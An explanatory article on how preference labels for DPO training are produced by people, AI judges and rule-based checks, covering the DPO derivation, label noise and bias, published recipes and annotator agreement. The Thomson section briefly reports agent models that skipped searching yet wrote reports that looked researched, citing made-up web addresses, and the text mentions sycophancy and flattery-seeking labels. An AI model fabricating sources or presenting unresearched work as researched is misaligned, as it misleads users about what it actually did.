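# Who labels the preferences in DPO-style training: people, AI judges and rule-based verifiers

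## What does DPO use a preference label for?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the model favour the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than it did at the start. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the most successful way of fitting a model's answers to what people want. DPO spread quickly, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used it or a variant of it.

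The preference label marks which response in a pair is preferred, and a person or a program has to assign it. The derivation of DPO, which starts from RLHF, shows how much the method depends on this label.

### The pipeline that DPO shortened

A language model first learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. Developers then train it to imitate good answers that people have written, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that developers rarely stop there because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct answer that a model could copy. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

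RLHF trains a model on such comparisons in three steps. First, developers collect labelled pairs by having the fine-tuned model write two answers to a prompt and a person pick the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to 21 language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the participant preferred that answer. The label records the choice but not the reason, which might have been the correct name, the caution or just the fuller reply.

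In the second step developers fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score. The pairs contain no scores, so a statistical assumption has to connect scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

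The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot show how good an answer is in absolute terms. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the same textbook, that a "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative beside it, and both may be wrong.

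The third step trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) pushes the policy toward higher scores. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

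The first part is the average score of the policy $\pi$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing answers unlike any the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores for those answers are unreliable.

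### What DPO removes and what it keeps

This objective has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ exactly would mean summing over every possible answer to the prompt, which is why the formula had been hard to use.

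Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the term cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a label through the policy and the reference policy, with no reward model anywhere. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the ideal one, and asking for the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed labels most probable, gives the DPO loss:

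$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ (the winner), the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset. Each log-ratio is positive if training has made that answer more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training has made it less probable.

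DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning algorithm, and the model doesn't write new answers during training. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and the pull toward the reference policy. It also keeps an implicit reward, since $\beta$ times the log-ratio acts as a score for each answer. Lambert thinks people often miss this and assume DPO learns no reward at all.

DPO also keeps the preference labels, and it uses them more directly. RLHF uses them to train a reward model, which then scores many answers that nobody compared. In standard DPO, the labelled pairs are the whole training signal. Several studies have found reinforcement learning slightly better than DPO, but Lambert judges that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

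### One pair, with the label both ways

For example, partway through training with $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, answer A in a pair might have a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference policy. Answer B might have a log-ratio of −1, which makes it about 37% as probable as under the reference policy. If the label marks A as chosen, the margin inside the loss is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3.

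The size and direction of the next update come from the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit score. The bracket on the right gives the direction, toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The $\sigma$ term in front of it is a weight, and it grows as the policy's own ranking of the pair departs from the label.

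| | A marked as chosen | B marked as chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Modelled probability of this label | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| Loss | 0.554 | 0.854 |
| Gradient weight | 0.426 | 0.574 |
| Effect of the update | favours A over B | favours B over A |

The prompt, the answers and all four probabilities behind the log-ratios are the same in both columns. Only the label differs, and swapping it reverses the update. The update also becomes about a third stronger, because the policy already ranked A higher and the swapped label marks A as the worse answer. A mistaken label on a pair that the policy already ranks correctly therefore produces a larger update than a correct label would.

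In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) call the two answers first and second, without saying which is better, and set $Z = 1$ if the labeller prefers the first and $Z = 0$ otherwise (this $Z$ is unrelated to the scaling term above). The label enters the loss only through the factor $2Z - 1$, which is +1 or −1, so it contributes only a sign showing which answer is preferred.

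The label records only the sign of a preference, so an overwhelming preference and a near tie both become +1. It also doesn't determine whether the probability of either answer rises or falls, since the loss rewards only a wider gap between them. Lambert notes that DPO can lower the probability of both answers as long as the rejected one falls further.

Over a whole dataset the signs sort a pool of answers into two heaps. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where that leads without relying on Bradley-Terry, on the simplifying assumption that chosen and rejected answers are independent draws. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, the policy that minimises the loss is

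$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Training raises the probability of whatever is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, whether or not the labeller had it in mind. Swapping every label inverts the fraction. The formula also shows that labels can only sort the answers already in the pool. Pan and colleagues prove that a good answer absent from all the pairs gains no probability, though this idealises real networks, in which changing the probability of one answer also affects others.

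### Prompts, answers, labels and optimiser

The phrase "human preference data" can mean that people wrote the prompts, the answers, the labels or all three. A DPO run involves four separate roles: someone writes the prompts, a generator produces the answers, a labeller labels each pair of answers, and an optimiser uses the labels to update the policy. In one experiment in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025), the prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The policy under training wrote two answers to each prompt, PairRM (a small model that compares answers) labelled them, and DPO was the optimiser.

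Any one of these roles can change without the others changing. In the Anthropic dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues used, people held the conversations and chose between the answers, but the answers came from a large language model whose identity the DPO team did not know. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites work in which a separate language model ranks the policy's answers, and other work in which the policy ranks its own. It may also matter whether the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. Lambert passes on a question, inspired by PPO's lead author John Schulman, about whether prompt writers should also judge the replies, since they might reward the answer that flatters them.

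The optimiser is the role most easily confused with the labeller, partly because a reward model can serve in either role. In RLHF, it supplies the score that PPO maximises. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, in which the reward model acts as the labeller. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. The DPO loss then trains the policy on these pairs, and the cycle repeats with new answers.

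Online DPO is one way to get on-policy data. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means data from the most recent version of the policy. Lambert explains that for preference pairs, people use it more loosely for answers from the model in training or a closely related model. Such data is useful because comparing two answers that the policy would never write teaches it little about the answers it does write.

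*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, tested this by training one model, EuroLLM-9B, on answers from another, aya-3B. This improved results by at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often left them flat or slightly worse, whereas training on its own answers put EuroLLM-9B ahead in 10 of 14 settings. However, Pan and colleagues cite earlier findings that relying heavily on on-policy data, meaning the model's own answers, can destabilise training and significantly reduce performance.

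On-policy data also requires more labels, because the model's new answers have to be labelled in every round, whereas a fixed dataset is labelled only once. Human labelling is slow and expensive, which is a large part of why automatic labellers are appealing.

### Who can supply the sign, and how it can be wrong

The DPO loss is the same whether the preference label comes from a person, a model or a rule. A person can read both answers and pick one. A language model can be instructed to do the same, as an LLM judge, or can learn from earlier labels to score answers, as a reward model. When the labels come from a model, the method is often called RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). A rule-based verifier, a program with a fixed test, can mark a correct solution to a maths problem as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. A rule can also decide the label before the answers are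 written. In one of Lambert's examples, a model writes a goldfish poem twice, once with the instruction to start each sentence with the letter g and once without it, and the first poem becomes the chosen answer to the prompt with the instruction.

Label noise is random error. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) models it as labels flipping at a fixed rate, regardless of what the answers contain. Suppose careful judges would prefer A to B 70% of the time, and 20% of the labels then flip at random. A now wins 62% of the comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). The preference for A looks weaker than it is, but the labels still favor A, and collecting more of them makes this clearer.

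Label bias is systematic error, which tends in one direction. Suppose B is the longer answer and the labeller likes length enough to pick B 60% of the time. Another thousand labels from that labeller will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) discuss human raters under strain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They point out that averaging more labels reduces independent errors centred on a stable preference, but may not remove a persistent shift in one direction. They have yet to test their hypothesis that strain shifts raters' choices in this way, but the statistics hold for any labeller.

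Whether a preference label is wrong depends on the target it is judged against. Xia and colleagues use human preference as the target, and define bias in AI labels as any gap between the probability that the AI prefers an answer and the probability that people do. That definition suits questions of tone or helpfulness. For a maths problem, the natural target is the correct solution, and a person who keeps choosing the more confidently worded of two answers is biased by that standard.

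## Who labels the pairs in published training recipes?

Most developers who have published a DPO recipe since late 2024 use language models and fixed rules to label their pairs. People labelled the pairs in some earlier recipes, although automatic labelling has been used since DPO was introduced.

### The first recipes, 2023 and 2024

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. For dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts, they reused comparisons that people had made for earlier RLHF projects. For film reviews, a language model continued the opening of a review in several ways, and a sentiment classifier (a model that tells positive text from negative) picked the more positive continuation, with no human comparisons. The same classifier could also score the trained model, so the team could measure how well DPO had learned what the labels rewarded.

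Later in 2023, Hugging Face released Zephyr, a small chat model. Its preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4, not people, had scored answers from a pool of models. In Lambert's description of how such scores become pairs, the highest-scoring answer is the chosen one and a randomly picked lower-scoring answer is the rejected one.

Meta used human annotators, the more expensive option, to label the pairs for Llama 3 in 2024. They compared answers over several rounds, and later rounds used answers from newer versions of the model, which kept the pairs close to on-policy.

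The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, returned to AI labels for Tülu 3 at the end of 2024. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that a GPT judge labelled the whole DPO dataset, choosing among answers from the policy and from other models. Unlike Zephyr, Tülu 3 was trained after DPO with RLVR, in which programs that check answers supply the reward.

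### Olmo 3: a fixed rule beside the judge

Ai2's next recipe relied less on the AI judge. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which Ai2 released along with their training data. The Instruct versions answer without first writing out a long chain of reasoning, and their DPO dataset has about 260,000 pairs.

Blank and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 labelled 125,000 pairs, picking the better and worse answers from the output of 23 open models. Another 125,000 pairs come from delta learning, which always marks the stronger model's answer as chosen and the weaker model's as rejected, without comparing the two answers. The stronger model was Qwen3-32B and the weaker one was Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters.

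The remaining 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations, which Ettinger and colleagues also labelled by delta learning. The two versions of each conversation differ only in the last reply, and the chosen reply comes from the stronger of two models (Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, or GPT-4o over GPT-3.5). In total, a fixed rule therefore determined about 135,000 of the 260,000 labels, or 52%. GPT-4.1 supplied the other 48%, and people supplied none.

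Ai2 had first tried to modernise the Tülu 3 method by replacing the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 and using newer models to write the answers. A 7-billion-parameter test model trained on the new pairs averaged 55.4 over nine benchmarks, against 55.5 with pairs from the previous generation, OLMo 2. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the newer generators were nearly all good, which left little difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

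They then made the rejected answers worse by having weak models contribute an answer to every prompt and always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer. The average rose to 57.4. Delta learning alone reached 57.6, and the two kinds of pairs together reached 60.4.

The team uses the last figure to argue for mixing the two, but more than two-thirds of the mixture's lead over delta learning alone comes from one benchmark. On BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the mixture scored 66.9 and delta learning scored 49.5. The mixture and delta learning were within a point of each other on six of the nine benchmarks, so the average makes the evidence that a judge adds something to the rule look stronger than it is.

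Ai2 dropped the judge from the DPO stage for Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, because a judge needs a varied pool of answers to choose from and few models with openly available reasoning existed to supply one. All the pairs come from delta learning, with 150,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 200,000 for the larger one.

The Instruct models also receive AI feedback after DPO, in the reinforcement learning stage. Qwen3-32B scores answers to general chat prompts, which make up about 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts in that stage, while programs check answers in maths, coding and precise instruction-following. A count of DPO labels alone would leave out Qwen3-32B's scores.

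Although no person labelled a pair, the researchers' own taste in answers also helped decide which model Ai2 released. They tried out candidate models and almost always preferred the ones that gave shorter, more direct answers, even though these scored lower on some benchmarks after DPO. They filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the chosen and rejected answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens (words or word fragments), and used their own impressions to help pick the final DPO model.

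### LLM-jp-4: one model as teacher and judge

Japan's LLM-jp project gave an even larger role to a single model. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe two models trained from scratch, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, each model wrote four answers to every DPO prompt. The judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It scored most answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and answers to prompts from a safety dataset from 1 to 5.

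The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. The team kept a helpfulness pair only if the best answer scored at least 7 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. They also removed pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Each model wrote its own answers and so has its own dataset, with 154,561 pairs left after filtering for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one.

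Only 1,193 of the smaller model's pairs, under 1%, come from the safety dataset. The rest carry a general helpfulness label.

Before gpt-oss-120b judged any preference pairs, it had written the reasoning and most of the answers that the models learned to imitate during supervised fine-tuning. It also rated those examples on five scales, and the team kept only the ones with full marks on all of them. DPO then trained the models to favour the answers that gpt-oss-120b judged best, and no reinforcement learning followed. None of these stages used a different judge to catch errors that gpt-oss-120b might consistently miss.

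Licences limited LLM-jp's choice of labeller. The team wants anyone to be able to reuse its models and data, so it rules out models whose terms restrict training on their output or are unclear about it. The excluded models include, among others, OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. This rules out the GPT judges used for Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. LLM-jp also rejects public datasets, even those with permissive licences, if it finds that an excluded model helped to make them.

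### Thomson: a different labeller for each kind of decision

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news information, further trained open-weight Qwen models for professional work. The company used DPO at several points in this process, with labels from different sources.

The first use was to change how the models handle contested political and historical subjects, and it produced an intermediate model called Snowdon. Subject-matter experts asked an early model questions and corrected its answers, guided by a written set of principles called the Public AI Constitution. They edited answers that needed only a small fix and rewrote those whose conclusions or framing were wrong. The corrected version became the chosen answer, and the original became the rejected one.

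These are unusual human labels because the Thomson experts wrote the better answer themselves, while Llama 3 annotators picked the better of two existing answers. Writing an answer takes longer but can produce one that no model had offered.

To get more pairs, the team had three open models rewrite answers under the same constitution. An LLM judge discarded rewrites that were outdated, vague or refusals. The team again paired each remaining rewrite with the original answer, using the rewrite as the chosen answer.

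The next round of DPO covered many subjects, including maths, safety and the company's own legal material. For the general subjects, several open models answered each question, and an LLM judge compared the answers in pairs, using a reference answer. The answer with the most wins became the chosen one. The runner-up usually became the rejected one, but if the policy's own answer came third or lower, the team used that instead. Chen and colleagues excluded models from the judge's family in case the judge favoured their answers.

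The company's archive allowed a stricter check. A model read a legal document and wrote a question that the document answers. Several models then answered the question, and a judge compared their answers. The judge also had the document, so it could reject a fluent answer that the document did not support. The expert's document served as the standard, although the expert who wrote it never saw the answers.

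A fixed procedure, rather than a judge, labeled some legal pairs. A language model first extracted the issues, facts and legal rules from a court opinion and recorded the links between them. The procedure then picked one issue, marked the rules linked to it as chosen and marked other rules from the same opinion as rejected. In one example, the issue was whether prosecutors had qualified immunity for directing a police investigation. The chosen rules dealt with the immunity of officials, and one of the rejected rules dealt with the liability of a city. Errors in the model's extraction can make the labels wrong.

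A final DPO round trained the model for agentic work, meaning tasks that it carries out in several steps with the help of tools. Here the task was to research a question and write a report. The team recorded complete research runs, went back to individual decisions in them, and had several models continue from the same point. How they labelled the alternatives depended on the decision:

- For planning and searching, Chen and colleagues had no reliable way to score quality automatically. They chose the continuation from the model that generally did better at research and rejected the one from a weaker model.
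- For summaries of documents and for final reports, no model was the most accurate every time. A factuality judge checked the claims in each version against the sources, and the team dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10.
- For steps where the model ought to look something up first, a program checked whether it had used a search tool. A full answer written without any search became the rejected one.

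The last rule targets models that sometimes skipped the search and wrote what looked like a researched report. A typical report of this kind cited seven made-up web addresses. A program can check whether a model called a tool, so a judge would add cost without adding accuracy. The program doesn't assess the quality of the search.

People also took part in this round. Experts wrote the research questions and listed what a competent report should contain, but they did not choose between the finished answers.

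### How far the labels have moved from people to machines

The table puts the recipes in order of date, with the number of pairs where it helps to show how much each labeller contributed.

| Recipe | Who wrote the answers | Who or what labelled them | Next training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO paper, film reviews (2023) | The fine-tuned model | A sentiment classifier | None |
| DPO paper, dialogue and summaries (2023) | Mostly language models | People | None |
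| Zephyr (2023) | A pool of models | GPT-4 | None |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Successive versions of Llama 3 | People | Further rounds |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | The policy and other models | A GPT judge | RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | Delta learning: 150,000 pairs (7B), 200,000 (32B) | Reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 23 open models for the judged pairs; stronger and weaker models for the rest | GPT-4.1: 125,000; delta learning: 135,000, including the multi-turn pairs | Reinforcement learning |
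| LLM-jp-4 (2026) | The fine-tuned model | gpt-oss-120b: 154,561 (8B), 144,131 (32B) | None |
| Snowdon (2026) | The original model; experts and open models for the revisions | Experts' corrections; a rule that prefers the screened rewrite | Further pre-training |
| Thomson, broad round (2026) | Open models and the policy | An LLM judge; a rule for some legal pairs | Agentic DPO |
| Thomson, agentic round (2026) | Several open models | Model strength, a factuality judge or a tool-use check | Reinforcement learning |

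Zephyr used GPT-4's labels in 2023, before Meta paid people to label pairs for Llama 3, so AI judges don't seem to have steadily replaced people. At that stage, a developer's choice of labeler probably depended more on its budget than on the year.

After Llama 3, no recipe in the table has people choosing between two finished answers. The seven rows come from only three organisations, so the evidence is weaker than the number of rows suggests. Tülu 3 and both versions of Olmo 3 are Ai2 projects, and Snowdon and Thomson belong to the same programme.

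Ai2 is the only developer here with several recent recipes to compare, and it has recently moved away from the LLM judge. A GPT model labelled all the pairs for Tülu 3, just under half for Olmo 3 Instruct and none for Olmo 3 Think. This is a second shift, after the one from human to AI labels, toward labels that follow from how the developers built the pair. The Thomson recipe partly makes the same shift, through its legal rules and tool-use check.

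The 2026 recipes that still use AI judges use open-weight ones. LLM-jp said it chose them because of licence terms, and Thomson Reuters also required permissive licences for the AI models it used.

### The recipes that are missing

Open projects are a skewed sample, partly because human labels are expensive. Lambert says that collecting human data well costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. In his example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. By comparison, Chen and colleagues put the cost of the larger Thomson model's final training run at under $450,000.

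New customers may also have to wait, since data companies tend to serve large or famous buyers first. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF skip human data for these reasons and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Their choice reflects what they could afford and organise, so it is poor evidence that AI labels are better.

However, cost cannot be the whole explanation. Thomson Reuters estimates the total cost of developing its models at about $40 million, including payments to experts, and it still had those experts write corrections, questions and marking criteria instead of choosing between answers. Writing such material may be a better use of a lawyer's time than ranking answers, although one company's decision is limited evidence.

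Secrecy also skews the sample of published recipes. Lambert notes that standard data contracts often forbid buyers to release the data. A team that pays for human labels may therefore be unable to publish them, while a team that uses an open-weight judge can publish everything. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data and their collection methods. The largest recent human preference datasets released for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project.

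The closed laboratories have disclosed parts of their methods, mostly from earlier models. In 2022, Anthropic published a picture of its labelling screen, which showed a worker talking to the model and choosing between two possible replies. OpenAI released the instructions it gave labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI has also shown ChatGPT users two answers and asked which they prefer, but a company can use such choices either to train the next model or only to compare existing ones.

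This evidence doesn't show the mix of labels behind current frontier models. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, but that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The shift away from human comparisons is well documented only for a handful of open projects, and the table has no recipes from the companies best able to pay for human labels.

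## How do people produce preference labels, and how far do they agree?

A human preference label starts as one person's choice between two answers. Other people's choices, a numerical scale and several filters may all change it before training. NVIDIA has published the full annotator instructions for one of its datasets, so the process is unusually easy to follow. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs labelled by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

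### One label from start to finish

The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and two models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. Annotators first decide whether to rate a task, and they skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, requests for unsafe content and several other kinds of prompt. The dataset therefore contains almost nothing about how people want a model to handle these prompts.

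Annotators score each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness, then compare the two. Overall helpfulness counts most in the comparison, followed by correctness and then clarity. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets those details right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first answer because it gets the main point right. They may check facts with a search engine but not a language model, and they write a sentence or two to justify their choice.

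Annotators record their choice on a six-point scale, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so they can't record a tie, although they can reject both answers as invalid. If two answers seem equally good, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one, which builds a mild preference for brevity into the labels. Lambert describes two alternatives, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. Anthropic used the eight-point scale in early work but reduced the ratings to binary labels for training.

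Between three and five people label each pair independently. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree most closely, average them and round the result to a whole number. If five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, the first three scores are kept and average −1.67, so the pair enters the dataset as −2. In DPO, the first answer is then the chosen one. The other two annotators preferred the second answer, one of them strongly, but their scores don't affect the result.

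Wang and colleagues drop a pair if the three closest scores still span more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone missed something important. If the average score rounds to zero, they publish the pair but don't train reward models on it.

Companies usually buy labels like these from a vendor. NVIDIA used Scale AI for most of the work and a firm called Translated for languages other than English. Lambert gives the example of a six-week, $500,000 contract. The early weekly batches help calibrate the task, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a buyer that falls behind can't easily postpone and may spend the last weeks collecting comparisons of answers from a model it no longer has confidence in.

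### Paid annotators, specialists and users

Pay and screening vary a good deal. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that annotators for Meta's Community Alignment dataset earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. These annotators went through training and took attention tests, and human auditors read their written explanations.

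NVIDIA used specialists to label difficult material. It required a relevant degree for science and mathematics prompts, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models, which suggests those companies thought expert labels were worth the money.

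Product users know what they wanted from an answer, but they have no labelling training or criteria. If an app shows them two answers and asks which they prefer, DPO can train on their choice. A thumbs up or down rates only one answer, so standard DPO can't use it without a second answer to the same prompt. Lambert mentions a related method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), that learns directly from ratings of single answers. Users' choices between two answers can also be noisy, for example when the answers are similar. ChatGPT once offered Lambert two replies that were very close in content.

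### How much annotators agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators make the same choice. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who label 100 pairs by tossing coins will agree on about 50 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 75 of 100 pairs and each picks the first answer half the time, their kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If they instead mark single answers as safe or harmful, and each marks 80% as safe, the agreement expected by chance rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the same 75% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.22.

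Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for biases that annotators share. If two annotators always choose the longer answer, and the longer answer comes first half the time, they agree perfectly and their kappa is 1.

For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreement in proportion to the square of the distance between two scores. Scores of −1 and 1 therefore count as a small disagreement, although they are opposite labels for DPO.

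Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, measured after they dropped every pair whose three closest scores spanned more than two points. The only opposing choices left were a −1 against a 1, so the figure is a poor guide to how often annotators agreed before filtering. Specialists were about as consistent as generalists, with kappas of 0.894 for science and mathematics and 0.897 for code, against 0.896 for general prompts. Specialists may still be needed, because annotators can agree on a wrong answer.

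*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with the disagreements left in and found far less agreement. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs had annotators who preferred opposite answers, even after the team set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The figure for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, was 24%. But HelpSteer2 isn't directly comparable with HelpSteer3-Preference, because its annotators scored each answer separately and the researchers inferred a preference from the difference.

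A small recent experiment also found low agreement. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online to compare answers from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues used to test DPO. The participants matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, whereas Anthropic's researchers and annotators had agreed with each other 63% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the kappas are about 0.12 and 0.26.

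| Dataset | Whose choices researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | The three closest of 3–5 annotators, after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3–5 annotators per pair, unfiltered | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| MultiPref | Four annotators per pair, unfiltered | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HH-RLHF | 50 new participants against the existing labels | 56.1% raw agreement |

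### Carelessness, unclear instructions and different values

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement that is noise, caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, from disagreement that is signal, which reflects people's beliefs and experiences. Inattention and unclear guidelines need different remedies, because replacing a careless annotator doesn't clarify an ambiguous question.

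Showing a person the same exchange twice can reveal careless scoring. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such repeats in PRISM, where participants score answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

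Ghafouri and colleagues attribute only four of the 44 cases to problems with the task, such as careless reading. In 25, they think the participant had no real preference, as with the greeting. In 14, they think the participant formed a preference on the spot. For example, one participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. The cases are hard to classify with confidence, and the team chose them because they were inconsistent, so the proportions don't describe PRISM as a whole. But they do suggest that attention checks alone won't produce stable labels.

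Asking annotators to explain their labels may not help an auditor much. In Wu's experiment, participants sometimes saw the answer they had rejected, presented as their choice, and were asked to justify it. With the other answer out of view, they failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials. Their explanations were about as long as those for their real choices, and one participant praised the accuracy of an answer that contained factual errors. An auditor therefore can't be sure that a convincing explanation gives the real reason for a label, although failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary.

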